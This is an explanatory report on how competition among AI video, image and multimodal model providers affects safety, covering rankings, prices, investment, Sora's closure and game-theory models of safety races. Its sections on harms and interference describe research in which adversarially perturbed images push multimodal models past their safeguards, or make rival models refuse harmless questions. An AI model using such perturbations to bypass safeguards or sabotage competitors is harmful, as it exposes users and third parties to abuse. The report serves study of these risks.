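# Competition Among Large Technology Firms and Startups in Generative Multimodal AI, and Its Effects on Safety

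## Multimodal models, their makers and what they compete for

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence model that takes in or produces more than one kind of media, such as text, images, video or sound. Generative multimodal models are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce four billion pictures a week. Large technology firms and startups compete to build such models and sell access to them. In this report, a provider is any company, large or small, that trains a model and offers it to others. Competition between providers affects safety in two ways. A provider may weaken its safeguards, meaning any measures that limit harm from a model, to keep up with the others. It may also benefit if a rival's model works badly.

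### How the models work

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that also accepts images, sound or video and answers in text. A media generator produces images, video, speech or music. Google sells both. Its general question-answering model, Gemini 4 Carbon, entered the public rankings in November 2026, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its media generator, Gemini Omni, turns any mix of text, pictures, video and voice recordings into a video clip, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*. Consumers often use both kinds of model in one product. For example, a ChatGPT user can ask a question about a photograph and then ask for a new picture in the same window.

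*Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts of a typical multimodal large language model: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. When a traveller photographs a station's departure board and types, "Which platform does the 9:40 leave from?", the photograph goes first to the vision encoder, a neural network usually trained on a large set of images, or of images paired with text. The encoder turns the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The language model cannot use the embedding directly because it works on tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text, so the projector, a second neural network, converts the embedding into the same format as the tokens. The system then joins the image's tokens to those of the question and feeds both to the language model,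 which produces its answer one token at a time.

At each step the language model computes the probability of every possible next token, given the image, the question and what it has already written. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This applies to a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" as much as to "Platform 6", since both are strings of tokens. Because the language model receives the photograph in the same form as the words, changing the photograph's pixels can alter the answer, just as changing the question can. The three-part design fits the open models that Shao and colleagues studied. Google describes Gemini as multimodal from the ground up, and a model built that way may not have three separate parts.

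Most image and video generators turn words into pictures by a method called diffusion. During training, software adds random noise to real pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise. A text encoder turns the prompt, say "a fox in the snow", into numbers that steer the network as it removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, until a picture of a fox in the snow remains. A video generator does this for all the frames of a clip together, so that the fox keeps its shape as it moves. Some image generators instead build the picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The newest video models generate sound along with the picture. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) presents Seedance 2.5, a model that produces 30 seconds of video with audio in a single pass and can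 draw on up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references.

### Who makes them

The providers differ most in what they own besides their models. Google has a cloud business, YouTube and a search engine, and its models cover nearly every medium. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page lists Nano Banana for images, Veo for video and Lyria for music alongside the general Gemini models. ByteDance, which makes Seedance, built TikTok. Kuaishou, which makes the Kling models, runs one of China's largest short-video apps, and Alibaba, which makes the Wan video models, has online shops and a cloud business. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes a general model called Muse Wonder. Such firms can add a new generator to an app people already use. Google did this with Omni, which it offered free on YouTube Shorts the week it launched.

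OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are general AI laboratories that started with language models and later added other media to different degrees. OpenAI still makes image generators but has left consumer video. Anthropic's Claude models gained the ability to read images in 2024. SpaceXAI grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI, which added an image generator to its Grok chatbot in 2024. xAI merged with X in 2025, so SpaceXAI is the only one of the three with a social network.

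Other companies made their names in particular media, such as Runway in video, Midjourney and the German startup Black Forest Labs in images, and ElevenLabs in speech. Shengshu, a Chinese company, makes video models. MiniMax, also Chinese, only partly fits this group because it trains general language models as well. Several providers across these groups, including Black Forest Labs and Alibaba, have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After release, the provider can no longer enforce its filters, and a user with some skill can remove them.

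Rivals in this industry are often each other's suppliers, customers or shareholders. *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI* (van der Veer and Bostoen, 2024) divides the industry into four layers (infrastructure, models, applications and users) and observes that startups such as OpenAI and Anthropic could not build leading models alone, so they got their computing power through partnerships with Microsoft, Amazon or Google. That was the situation in late 2023, and the pattern has since spread to video. 经济参考报's *融资密集落地 AI视频大模型竞速商业化* (2026), an article in a Chinese business daily, describes the country's internet giants as both investors and competitors, with Alibaba's cloud arm leading an investment in Shengshu and joining one in Kling. Runway, which has its own video model, also sells access to other companies' models. Its *Product Updates & Changelog* lists image models from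 MiniMax, Kling and another startup, Ideogram, all added in one week of November 2026. Such ties give a provider good reason to keep a rival in business, but they also allow some providers to cut a rival off.

### What they compete for

Companies compete first for users, and media generators have proved a fast way to win them. When OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, 100 million people signed up within a week, according to the software developer Simon Willison. He attributed its success to the pleasure people take in pictures of themselves, their friends and their families. The ability to work on real faces thus attracts users, but it also creates much of the potential for abuse. Use has continued to grow. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) gives a weekly count of three billion images for September 2026, and the company reported four billion two months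 later.

Computing power is scarcer than users, and a provider that makes both language models and video has to divide the same chips between them. OpenAI's video app, Sora, went viral after its launch in September 2025, but six months later the company announced that it would close it. Axios explained in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that Sora was using a great deal of computing power when every leading laboratory was short of it, and that OpenAI was facing stronger competition from Anthropic and Google. An OpenAI spokesperson also mentioned growing demand for computing power in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The app stopped working on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end of the service for developers in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

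Training data and skilled staff matter for a similar reason, since even a company with money cannot get either quickly. A company with a video platform already has an enormous stock of clips, while a startup has to license its material or collect it from the web. Providers say little about what they train on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that one reason is to protect a competitive advantage, and that this silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. A July 2026 item in DoNews' *AI视频*, a Chinese news feed on AI video, reported that Kling was raising money for data centres and hiring.

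Licences are the newest thing these companies compete for. A provider that has a film studio's permission can offer characters that its rivals cannot lawfully copy. PocketGamer.biz's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video-generation app less than two years after launch* noted that the closure of Sora ended such an arrangement between OpenAI and Disney. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) valued the deal at $1 billion. A licensing partner has its own reputation to protect and can ask for safeguards in return for its characters, so competition for licences may counteract the haste that competition for users encourages.

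### The harms, and who bears them

Sexual images of real people, made without their consent, are the best-documented harm. A generator can use a few photographs of a person to place them in an explicit scene, and most apps sold for this purpose are designed to target women. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2 percent said someone had made such images of them. Schools have reported pupils doing this to classmates. Good statistics are still lacking, because most of what researchers know comes from incident databases and journalism, which miss unreported cases.

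Impersonation for money relies mainly on audio. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 percent of the time, and criminals have used cloned voices and faked video to pose as relatives in trouble or executives ordering a transfer. Using a person's voice or face can also harm them when no fraud is involved. DoNews reported that in February 2026 the agent of the actor Stephen Chow objected to the many AI videos using Chow's likeness, and that ByteDance suspended the Seedance 2.0 feature that used real people as source material.

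Generators can also produce news footage of events that never took place. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, viewers recognised only 10.7 percent of AI-generated videos as such, and warning labels raised the figure to just 21.6 percent. The extent of the harm outside the laboratory is less certain, since only about 1 percent of the content that social media sites flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated.

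MLLMs raise different concerns. They still have the hazards of general models, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, after a provider adds image and audio input. The new inputs also give attackers another way to bypass safeguards. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that is computed to make a model err and is too small for people to notice. Shao and colleagues review earlier work in which perturbed images led models to answer harmful questions that their safeguards should have blocked.

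Many of these harms are what economists call externalities, effects on people outside the transaction that causes them. If an MLLM misreads the departure board, the customer misses the train and may try another company's model next time, so competition punishes the mistake. If a model produces a sexual deepfake, the customer gets what they ordered, and the woman in the picture can't punish the provider by switching to a competitor because she was never a customer. Bengio and colleagues use this case to illustrate a market failure, in which the price of making a product leaves out part of its cost to society. Courts could make the provider pay for some of the harm, but it is often hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread over the company that trained the model, the one that built the app and the person who typed the prompt. The harm also outlasts the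 product. Field's report on Sora's closure appeared alongside complaints from civil society about the lack of redress for people its videos had hurt.

Externalities can also be benefits, and some safeguards mainly benefit people other than the provider and its customers. One example is a watermark, a signal that a provider places in generated media so that software can later tell where it came from. Every Omni clip carries a watermark called SynthID, which people can check for in the Gemini app, Chrome or Google Search. It mostly helps viewers who come across the clip somewhere else. The provider pays for it, and the customer who made the clip may well prefer not to have it. Skilled users can also remove watermarks, most easily when they run an open-weight model themselves. A provider that considers only its paying customers therefore has weak commercial reasons to invest in watermarks.

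### Competition, races to the bottom and interference

Rivalry does not necessarily make these models more dangerous. On 5 November 2026 Google released a new version of Omni that raised the maximum clip length from 10 seconds to 15 (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*) and cut the price by 30 percent (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). In ordinary competition like this, a provider improves its own product, customers benefit, and rivals have to respond. Such competition can still add to harm even if providers weaken no safeguards, because fraudsters also get longer, cheaper clips.

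A race to the bottom is a process in which each provider weakens its safeguards because its rivals have done so or might, leaving all of them with less safety than they would jointly choose. For example, two companies might each be about to launch a video generator that accepts photographs of real people. Both would like to spend two more months on the filter that blocks sexual images, but only if the other also waits. Neither can count on that, and a company that waits alone will lose users to the other, so both launch immediately with a weaker filter. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

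To establish a race, one has to show that rivals' behaviour, or the fear of it, caused a weaker safeguard. A bad filter alone is not enough evidence, because the provider may have been careless or may have judged that customers dislike refusals, and would then have done the same without any rivals. Pressure from rivals can even have the opposite effect. Sora's deepfakes had raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, but when OpenAI withdrew Sora, it cited its focus and its need for computing power.

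Interference is conduct by which a provider makes a rival's model or service worse, more expensive or harder to reach, rather than improving its own. Shao and colleagues devised one form of it, in which a provider publishes subtly altered images that cause competitors' MLLMs to refuse harmless questions about them, while its own model answers as usual. They studied this in a laboratory and do not report that any company has done it. The provider in their scenario does not change its own safeguards, and customers who switch to it out of annoyance get a model no better than it was before the attack.

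## What market data show: rankings, prices, investment and exits

Arena (2026), a website known as LMArena until early 2026, ranks AI models by public vote. On 1 December 2026, eight companies had a video generator within 85 points of Google's best in its text-to-video ranking. A gap of 85 points means that viewers prefer Google's clip about 62 times in 100. Providers use these rankings in their advertising. In August, Microsoft announced an image model under the headline *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026).

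### How votes become scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, sees two clips from unnamed models and picks the better one. Software then looks for the set of scores that best fits all the votes. The scale comes from chess, where Arpad Elo devised it to rate players. If *d* is the first model's score minus the second's, the first should win this share of the votes:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two models have equal scores, *d* is zero and each wins half the votes. If one leads by 50 points, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, so the leader wins 1/1.75 of the votes, or 57 percent. A 240-point lead would give it 80 percent.

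The table gives Arena's scores for 1 December, with the best model from each of seven providers.

| Model | Provider | Text to video | Image to video | Median cost of a text-to-video clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | 1,541 | 1,510 | $0.70 |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | 1,505 | 1,498 | $1.54 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1,487 | 1,453 | $0.96 |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | 1,487 | 1,495 | $2.31 |
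| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | 1,476 | 1,483 | $2.00 |
| MiniMax H3 (open-weight) | MiniMax | 1,456 | 1,495 | $0.80 |
| FLUX 3 Video | Black Forest Labs | 1,456 | 1,451 | $0.85 |

Google leads Kling in text-to-video, winning 55 of every 100 votes between them. In animating still pictures, the top four models are within 15 points of one another, and viewers can hardly tell them apart.

The top-ranked company also changes. Google held the first three places in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) in mid-December 2025. By 12 May 2026, ByteDance was first and Alibaba second, with Google's best model 85 points behind in Arena's scores. By December, Google was first again.

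Companies are less evenly matched in image generation. In late September 2026, OpenAI led Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, another ranking based on blind comparisons, with 1,195 points. SpaceXAI was 42 points behind, Microsoft 47 and Google 71. These gaps imply that OpenAI would win 56 to 60 percent of the votes against each of them. The spread was wider in Arena's ranking for art prompts on 29 November, where OpenAI led Microsoft by 46 points and Google by 148.

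Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful. On Arena, MiniMax H3's text-to-video score is 95 percent of the top score, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would raise that figure to 97 percent without changing any predicted votes.

### Flaws in the rankings

The size of a model's lead can depend heavily on who runs the comparison. When OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came out in April 2026, it led Arena by more than 240 points, which Duke University's *A New Top Banana* (2026) called the largest gap in the leaderboard's history. In Artificial Analysis' September table, the same model was only 47 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2, the rival the Duke article compares it with. The two sites use different prompts, voters and model settings, and any of these could explain the difference.

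Singh, Nan and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena's ranking of text chatbots. They found that a few providers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Because scores are noisy, a provider that picks the best of many can rank higher through luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

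The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. A provider that sees more of the voters' prompts can train its models for them, and the researchers estimated that even limited extra data could improve a model's results on such prompts by up to 112 percent.

LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any provider could submit more versions for testing and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. New votes after release do gradually correct a score that was high by luck, but only if the provider releases the version that earned it. Meta had not released the version of Llama 4 that ranked highly, which was a variant tuned for conversation, and LMArena tightened its rules after the discovery. LMArena also said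 it would change how it chose models for comparison.

Exposure was still very uneven in video a year later. Between 6 March and 12 May 2026, the total number of votes in Arena's text-to-video table rose by about 174,000. The count for what appears to be a single xAI model rose from 33,739 to 108,058, which would put it in more than 40 percent of the new comparisons. The cause may be harmless, since some models are cheaper and faster to run than others. Extra votes do not raise a model's score, but they make the score more certain and give the provider more prompts to learn from.

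Artificial Analysis's *Video Model Comparisons* page instead attributes its scores to "validated private evaluators". Their votes are harder for outsiders to rig, but a selected panel may not share the tastes of ordinary customers.

### Prices and the pace of release

Generating video has become much cheaper. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* listed Google's Veo 3.1 at 40 cents a second and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro at 50 cents. Google then sold Gemini Omni Flash to developers for 10 cents a second, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*, and November's 30 percent cut would bring that to about 7 cents. The Veo price is for higher-resolution video, which explains part of the difference. But Arena's median costs fell similarly, from $3.20 a clip for Veo 3.1 with sound to $0.70 for Omni 1.2. The newer model should also win about 73 percent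 of votes against Veo 3.1.

Prices for AI video in China have moved in both directions. 光锥智能's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体, traces the current price war to MiniMax's launch of H3 in July. In October, Kling charged about 0.9 yuan (13 US cents) per second of 720p video. Shengshu's new Vidu Q4 cost about 0.6 yuan per second at the same resolution when generating video from an image, and an introductory offer started at 0.09 yuan. ByteDance charged about 50 percent more for Seedance 2.5 than for its predecessor.

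Customers may accept a higher price if they throw away fewer clips. 光锥智能 cites a brokerage estimate that Seedance 2.0 produced a usable clip on up to 90 percent of first attempts, against an earlier industry average of about 20 percent. At 90 percent, a studio pays for an average of 1.1 clips to get one it can use, down from five at 20 percent, so the cost of usable footage can fall by more than three quarters at the same list price. List prices are also weak evidence of what a clip costs to make, because a company with enough capital can sell below cost to win users.

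Companies release new models every few months, sometimes in direct response to a rival. Gemini's monthly users rose from 450 million in July 2025 to 650 million in October, after Google released its Nano Banana image generator in August. Google followed with Nano Banana Pro on 20 November, and Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025) described OpenAI's December release as an attempt to outpace it. OpenAI's next main image models came four, nine and eleven months later. Microsoft released image models even more often, with eight between November 2025 and September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis.

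### Open-weight models

Open-weight video models have nearly caught up with the leading models. In March 2026 the best one on Arena was 202 points behind the leader in text-to-video, a gap at which it would lose about three votes in four. By December MiniMax H3 had cut the gap to 85 points, and it ranked third in Arena's separate table for animating still pictures. In August it had come second in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, seven points behind Seedance 2.0.

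Animating a photograph is also the task that matters most for videos of real people made without their consent. For this task, someone who runs a model privately to avoid a provider's filters no longer has to accept a much worse result. Open-weight models are still much worse at generating images. In Artificial Analysis' September table, the best one, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, was 160 points behind OpenAI, which means losing 72 votes in 100.

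### Investment and cross-ownership

Investors have put large sums into Chinese video AI companies. Kling raised nearly $3 billion in 2026, the most any video-model company had raised, at an expected valuation of about $18 billion. 经济参考报 reported in August that Kling and three other Chinese companies had together raised nearly 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in three months. Kling's revenue exceeded 650 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026, over four times as much as a year earlier. Its annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year) was close to $500 million in March. The expected valuation was about 36 times that figure, which makes sense only if investors expect fast growth to continue.

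Like Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu compete with Kling and have invested in it. Tencent, which makes the HunyuanVideo models, co-led the funding round, and Baidu, which has its own image generators, joined it. Alibaba has invested most widely, with stakes in Kling and Shengshu and a lead role in a round for 爱诗科技, the company behind PixVerse.

Owning a stake in a rival reduces a company's incentive to compete with it, but a small stake reduces it only slightly. Suppose Tencent owned 5 percent of Kling and could win over customers who bring Kling $100 in profit. Tencent would gain the $100 and lose $5 through its shares. It would still have a strong incentive to compete, and if it could get away with interfering with Kling, the stake alone would do little to deter it. Shareholders may also learn about a company's plans or influence them, depending on the rights they negotiated.

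CITIC Securities, which was a lead investor in Kling, expects fewer than ten video-model companies to survive in the long run, with three or four at the top. It bases this forecast on an analogy with the video-game engine industry, which took almost thirty years to settle.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI left the video market while its model was still competitive. On 6 March 2026, its best video generator ranked fourth on Arena, 14 points behind Google's, a difference within the margin of error. On 24 March, the company announced it would close Sora. The app shut in April, with the developer service to follow in September.

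Disney's deal with OpenAI, which ended with Sora, covered more than 200 characters, and Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, according to a source quoted by Axios. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, with no cash licensing fee.

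The shortage of computing power that OpenAI gave as its reason also affects its other products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company often holds back models and features because of it. Demand had also weakened, with downloads down 45 percent by January. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* says the lack of growth was probably decisive, and also cites copyright pressure, the difficulty of moderating content, and Chinese models that did better at lower prices. The rankings only partly support the point about Chinese models. In early March, no Chinese model ranked above OpenAI's best on Arena, but by May ByteDance was 89 points ahead of OpenAI's best.

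These explanations are consistent if OpenAI had more profitable uses for the same chips. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable investments, and The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown* identifies these as coding tools and services for business customers. Suppose an hour on a chip earns $3 from video and $5 from coding. A company with spare chips would sell both, but one that is short of chips would drop video even though it makes money. Kling has no coding business of that size, so it would still benefit from using its chips to earn $3 from video.

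Keeping up with the leader would have cost OpenAI more each month. Sora 2 Pro was still listed in Arena's table on 1 December, with 1,368 points. That was almost the same score as OpenAI's best model had in March, but by December the leader was 173 points ahead.

Sora may return under another company. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. Its founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former head Bill Peebles and former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. The startup would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it. OpenAI would receive shares in return, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The two sides had not settled terms, and 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, adds that it was unclear whether the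 startup would get the model's weights. With the weights, the startup could retrain the model and might also decide which of OpenAI's safeguards to keep.

### Concentration and the chances of new entrants

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If four providers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index, about 3.3 in this example. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

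Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a concentration index of 1,149 for the use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many providers. A market split equally among about nine companies would have the same index. The largest provider had 19 percent of use on 20 July 2026, the day of the count. Akimitsu found far more concentration further up the supply chain, with an index of 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and a single company supplying about 86 percent of AI accelerators. Competing model providers therefore depend on hardware that very few companies control, and the chip shortage that OpenAI blamed for Sora's end starts in that hardware supply.

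The OpenRouter figure mainly reflects developers' use of language models, so it does not measure competition in media generation. It leaves out the billions of pictures people make in ChatGPT and the clips they make in Gemini or on YouTube. Developers who choose OpenRouter also want to switch easily between providers, so their use is probably spread across more providers than that of ordinary customers, who tend to use whatever generator comes with an app. An index for video would need each provider's share of clips or sales, and it would still count Kling as independent of Tencent and Alibaba.

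In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect concentration to increase because they think incumbents in generative AI will win through complementary assets. These are the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that a company needs to profit from an invention. A startup may match an incumbent's model, but it still has to rent computing power and find customers, often through the companies it competes with. The paper covers generative AI in general and predates most of today's video models.

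Seven companies held the first 21 places in Artificial Analysis' September image rankings: OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance. The highest-ranked specialist, Black Forest Labs, was 22nd. Microsoft's first model scored 864 points in November 2025, and the company gained 284 points over the next nine months, an improvement few startups could afford. Specialists can also fall quickly in the rankings. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, Runway's Gen-4.5 was among the leading video models that xAI's Grok Imagine overtook early in 2026. By December, no Runway model was in Arena's top fifteen.

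Video offers better evidence that startups can compete with large firms. MiniMax and Black Forest Labs are within 85 points of Google in text-to-video, and both charge far less per clip than ByteDance. Kling is harder to classify because it raises money like a startup but was developed inside Kuaishou, with the support of a short-video platform. New companies are also entering the market. The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* describes their startup's plans to train its own models, which would make it a new competitor even without Sora. OpenAI left video despite having one of the world's most popular apps and a contract with Disney.

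New entrants can therefore still build a good video model. Incumbents seem better able to stay in the market after falling behind, because a company like Google can fund its next model from its other businesses, while a startup has to raise the money. Two years of rankings aren't enough to tell whether that advantage will leave only a handful of providers.

### Why a high rank is no evidence of safety

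Voters on Arena judge how good a clip looks and how well it follows the prompt. When a generator refuses a prompt, there is no clip to vote for, so the site must either drop the comparison or let the other model win. A refusal doesn't raise the model's score even if it prevented a sexual deepfake, and neither does a watermark that voters can't see. If a model gains 50 points after an update, readers can't tell from the score whether the provider trained it better or loosened its filters.

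Release dates and prices are just as ambiguous. Two months between models may mean that testing was rushed, or that the update was small and needed little testing. A price cut may reflect more efficient software or money saved on moderation. To find out whether competition weakened a safeguard, someone would have to run the same harmful prompts on a company's model before and after a rival's launch, and then learn from inside the company why the results changed.

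## Economic models of cutting safety and of harming a rival

Economists use game theory to work out when a company would gain by weakening a safeguard or damaging a competitor. Their models help to identify which facts matter, such as how soon a company can see what its rivals are doing and how much of any resulting harm it has to pay for. The models can't establish what any company has done.

### Two image generators and a filter

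Suppose two companies each sell an image generator and must decide whether to keep a filter that blocks sexual images of real people. If both keep it, each earns $10 million a month. If only one drops it, that company earns $13 million because it attracts customers who dislike refusals, and the other earns $7 million. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other, but some advertisers avoid both, and each earns $9 million.

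| | B keeps the filter | B drops the filter |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the filter** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 13 |
| **A drops the filter** | A earns 13, B earns 7 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

Company A earns more without its filter whatever B does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if B keeps its filter, and 9 instead of 7 if B drops it. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop their filters and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice.

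This is a race to the bottom only because both companies earn less without filters (9) than with them (10). If both earned 11 without filters, they would still drop them, but both would gain and have no reason to agree on anything safer, even though the people in the pictures would be just as badly off.

Suppose each unfiltered generator does harm worth 6 to those people. With both filters, the total value is 20. With neither, it is 18 in profits minus 12 in harm, or 6. The companies together lose 2 and outsiders lose 12, so most of the damage does not appear in the companies' accounts. Merging the companies would not fully solve this, because an owner of both generators would earn 20 with either one filter or two, and would have no financial reason to keep the second.

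A regulator could fine each provider that has no filter. If its rival keeps the filter, a company that drops its own earns 13 minus the fine, which is less than the 10 it would earn by keeping it if the fine exceeds 3. If its rival has dropped the filter, the company earns 9 minus the fine by doing the same, which is less than the 7 it would earn by keeping it if the fine exceeds 2. A fine above 3 therefore makes both companies keep the filter, even though it may be only half the harm. With a fine of 2.5, one company still drops its filter and earns 10.5, while the other keeps its filter and earns 7, and neither would gain by switching. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 to make both companies keep the filter.

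### Races toward a shared disaster

Most formal models of AI races are about a different hazard, a catastrophe that would ruin every provider, such as losing control of a very powerful system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early example. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, set by chance, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

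Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*en*)

or the teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the safety each one chooses, and doubling their enmity does the same. A larger μ means that skill matters more than haste, so teams take fewer risks.

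Knowledge also increases the danger. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas when each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, but in the second case it can make disaster less likely if skill matters a great deal, because a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With μ, the importance of skill, at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

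The model's weak point is that each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. It also has only one winner, whereas several companies sell video generators at the same time, and a company that falls behind can catch up with its next release.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each spends a larger share of its budget on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a company that quits would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe,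 so it may as well stay and try to win.

The effect of bigger budgets also depends on the number of companies. Bigger budgets always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few companies, they can also lower the risk because each company can afford more safety work. The paper therefore finds some merit in limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. This advice assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that speed and safety use the same resources. A filter on an image generator may cost little to run compared with the revenue lost from customers it turns away, in which case a larger budget would do little to keep the company from removing it.

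#### When companies can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they advance their capabilities at any time, from zero to a maximum speed of one. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, below that maximum. The companies risk a disaster only if the more advanced one exceeds the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's increases.

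The result depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing forever once a company reaches the safety limit. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

If *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies race. They cannot sustain joint pacing, in which both advance only as fast as safety does, because either would gain by breaking away even if the other followed. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Only the leader's capability creates danger in this model, so the leader can make itself safer by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

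Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The companies earn more if both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that always races gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit. It gets 0.3448 if it races from the start, which is only 1.5 percent more but still makes slowing down a mistake.

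Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster and companies are more patient, but secrecy makes it harder because a company that develops a model privately can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, joint pacing then survives only if the delay between development and release is short enough, or if the hazard is high enough to sustain it whatever the delay. The analysis assumes that both companies know the safety limit and cannot change it. In practice, companies dispute how dangerous their models are, and their safety research affects the limit.

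A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), assumes that a company that stops can't start again and that the danger comes from developing a technology, not from using it. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Trust also matters. If each company thinks it likely enough that its rival will not stop under any circumstances, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, faster detection can make an early stop harder to achieve, because each company then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping early becomes possible again.

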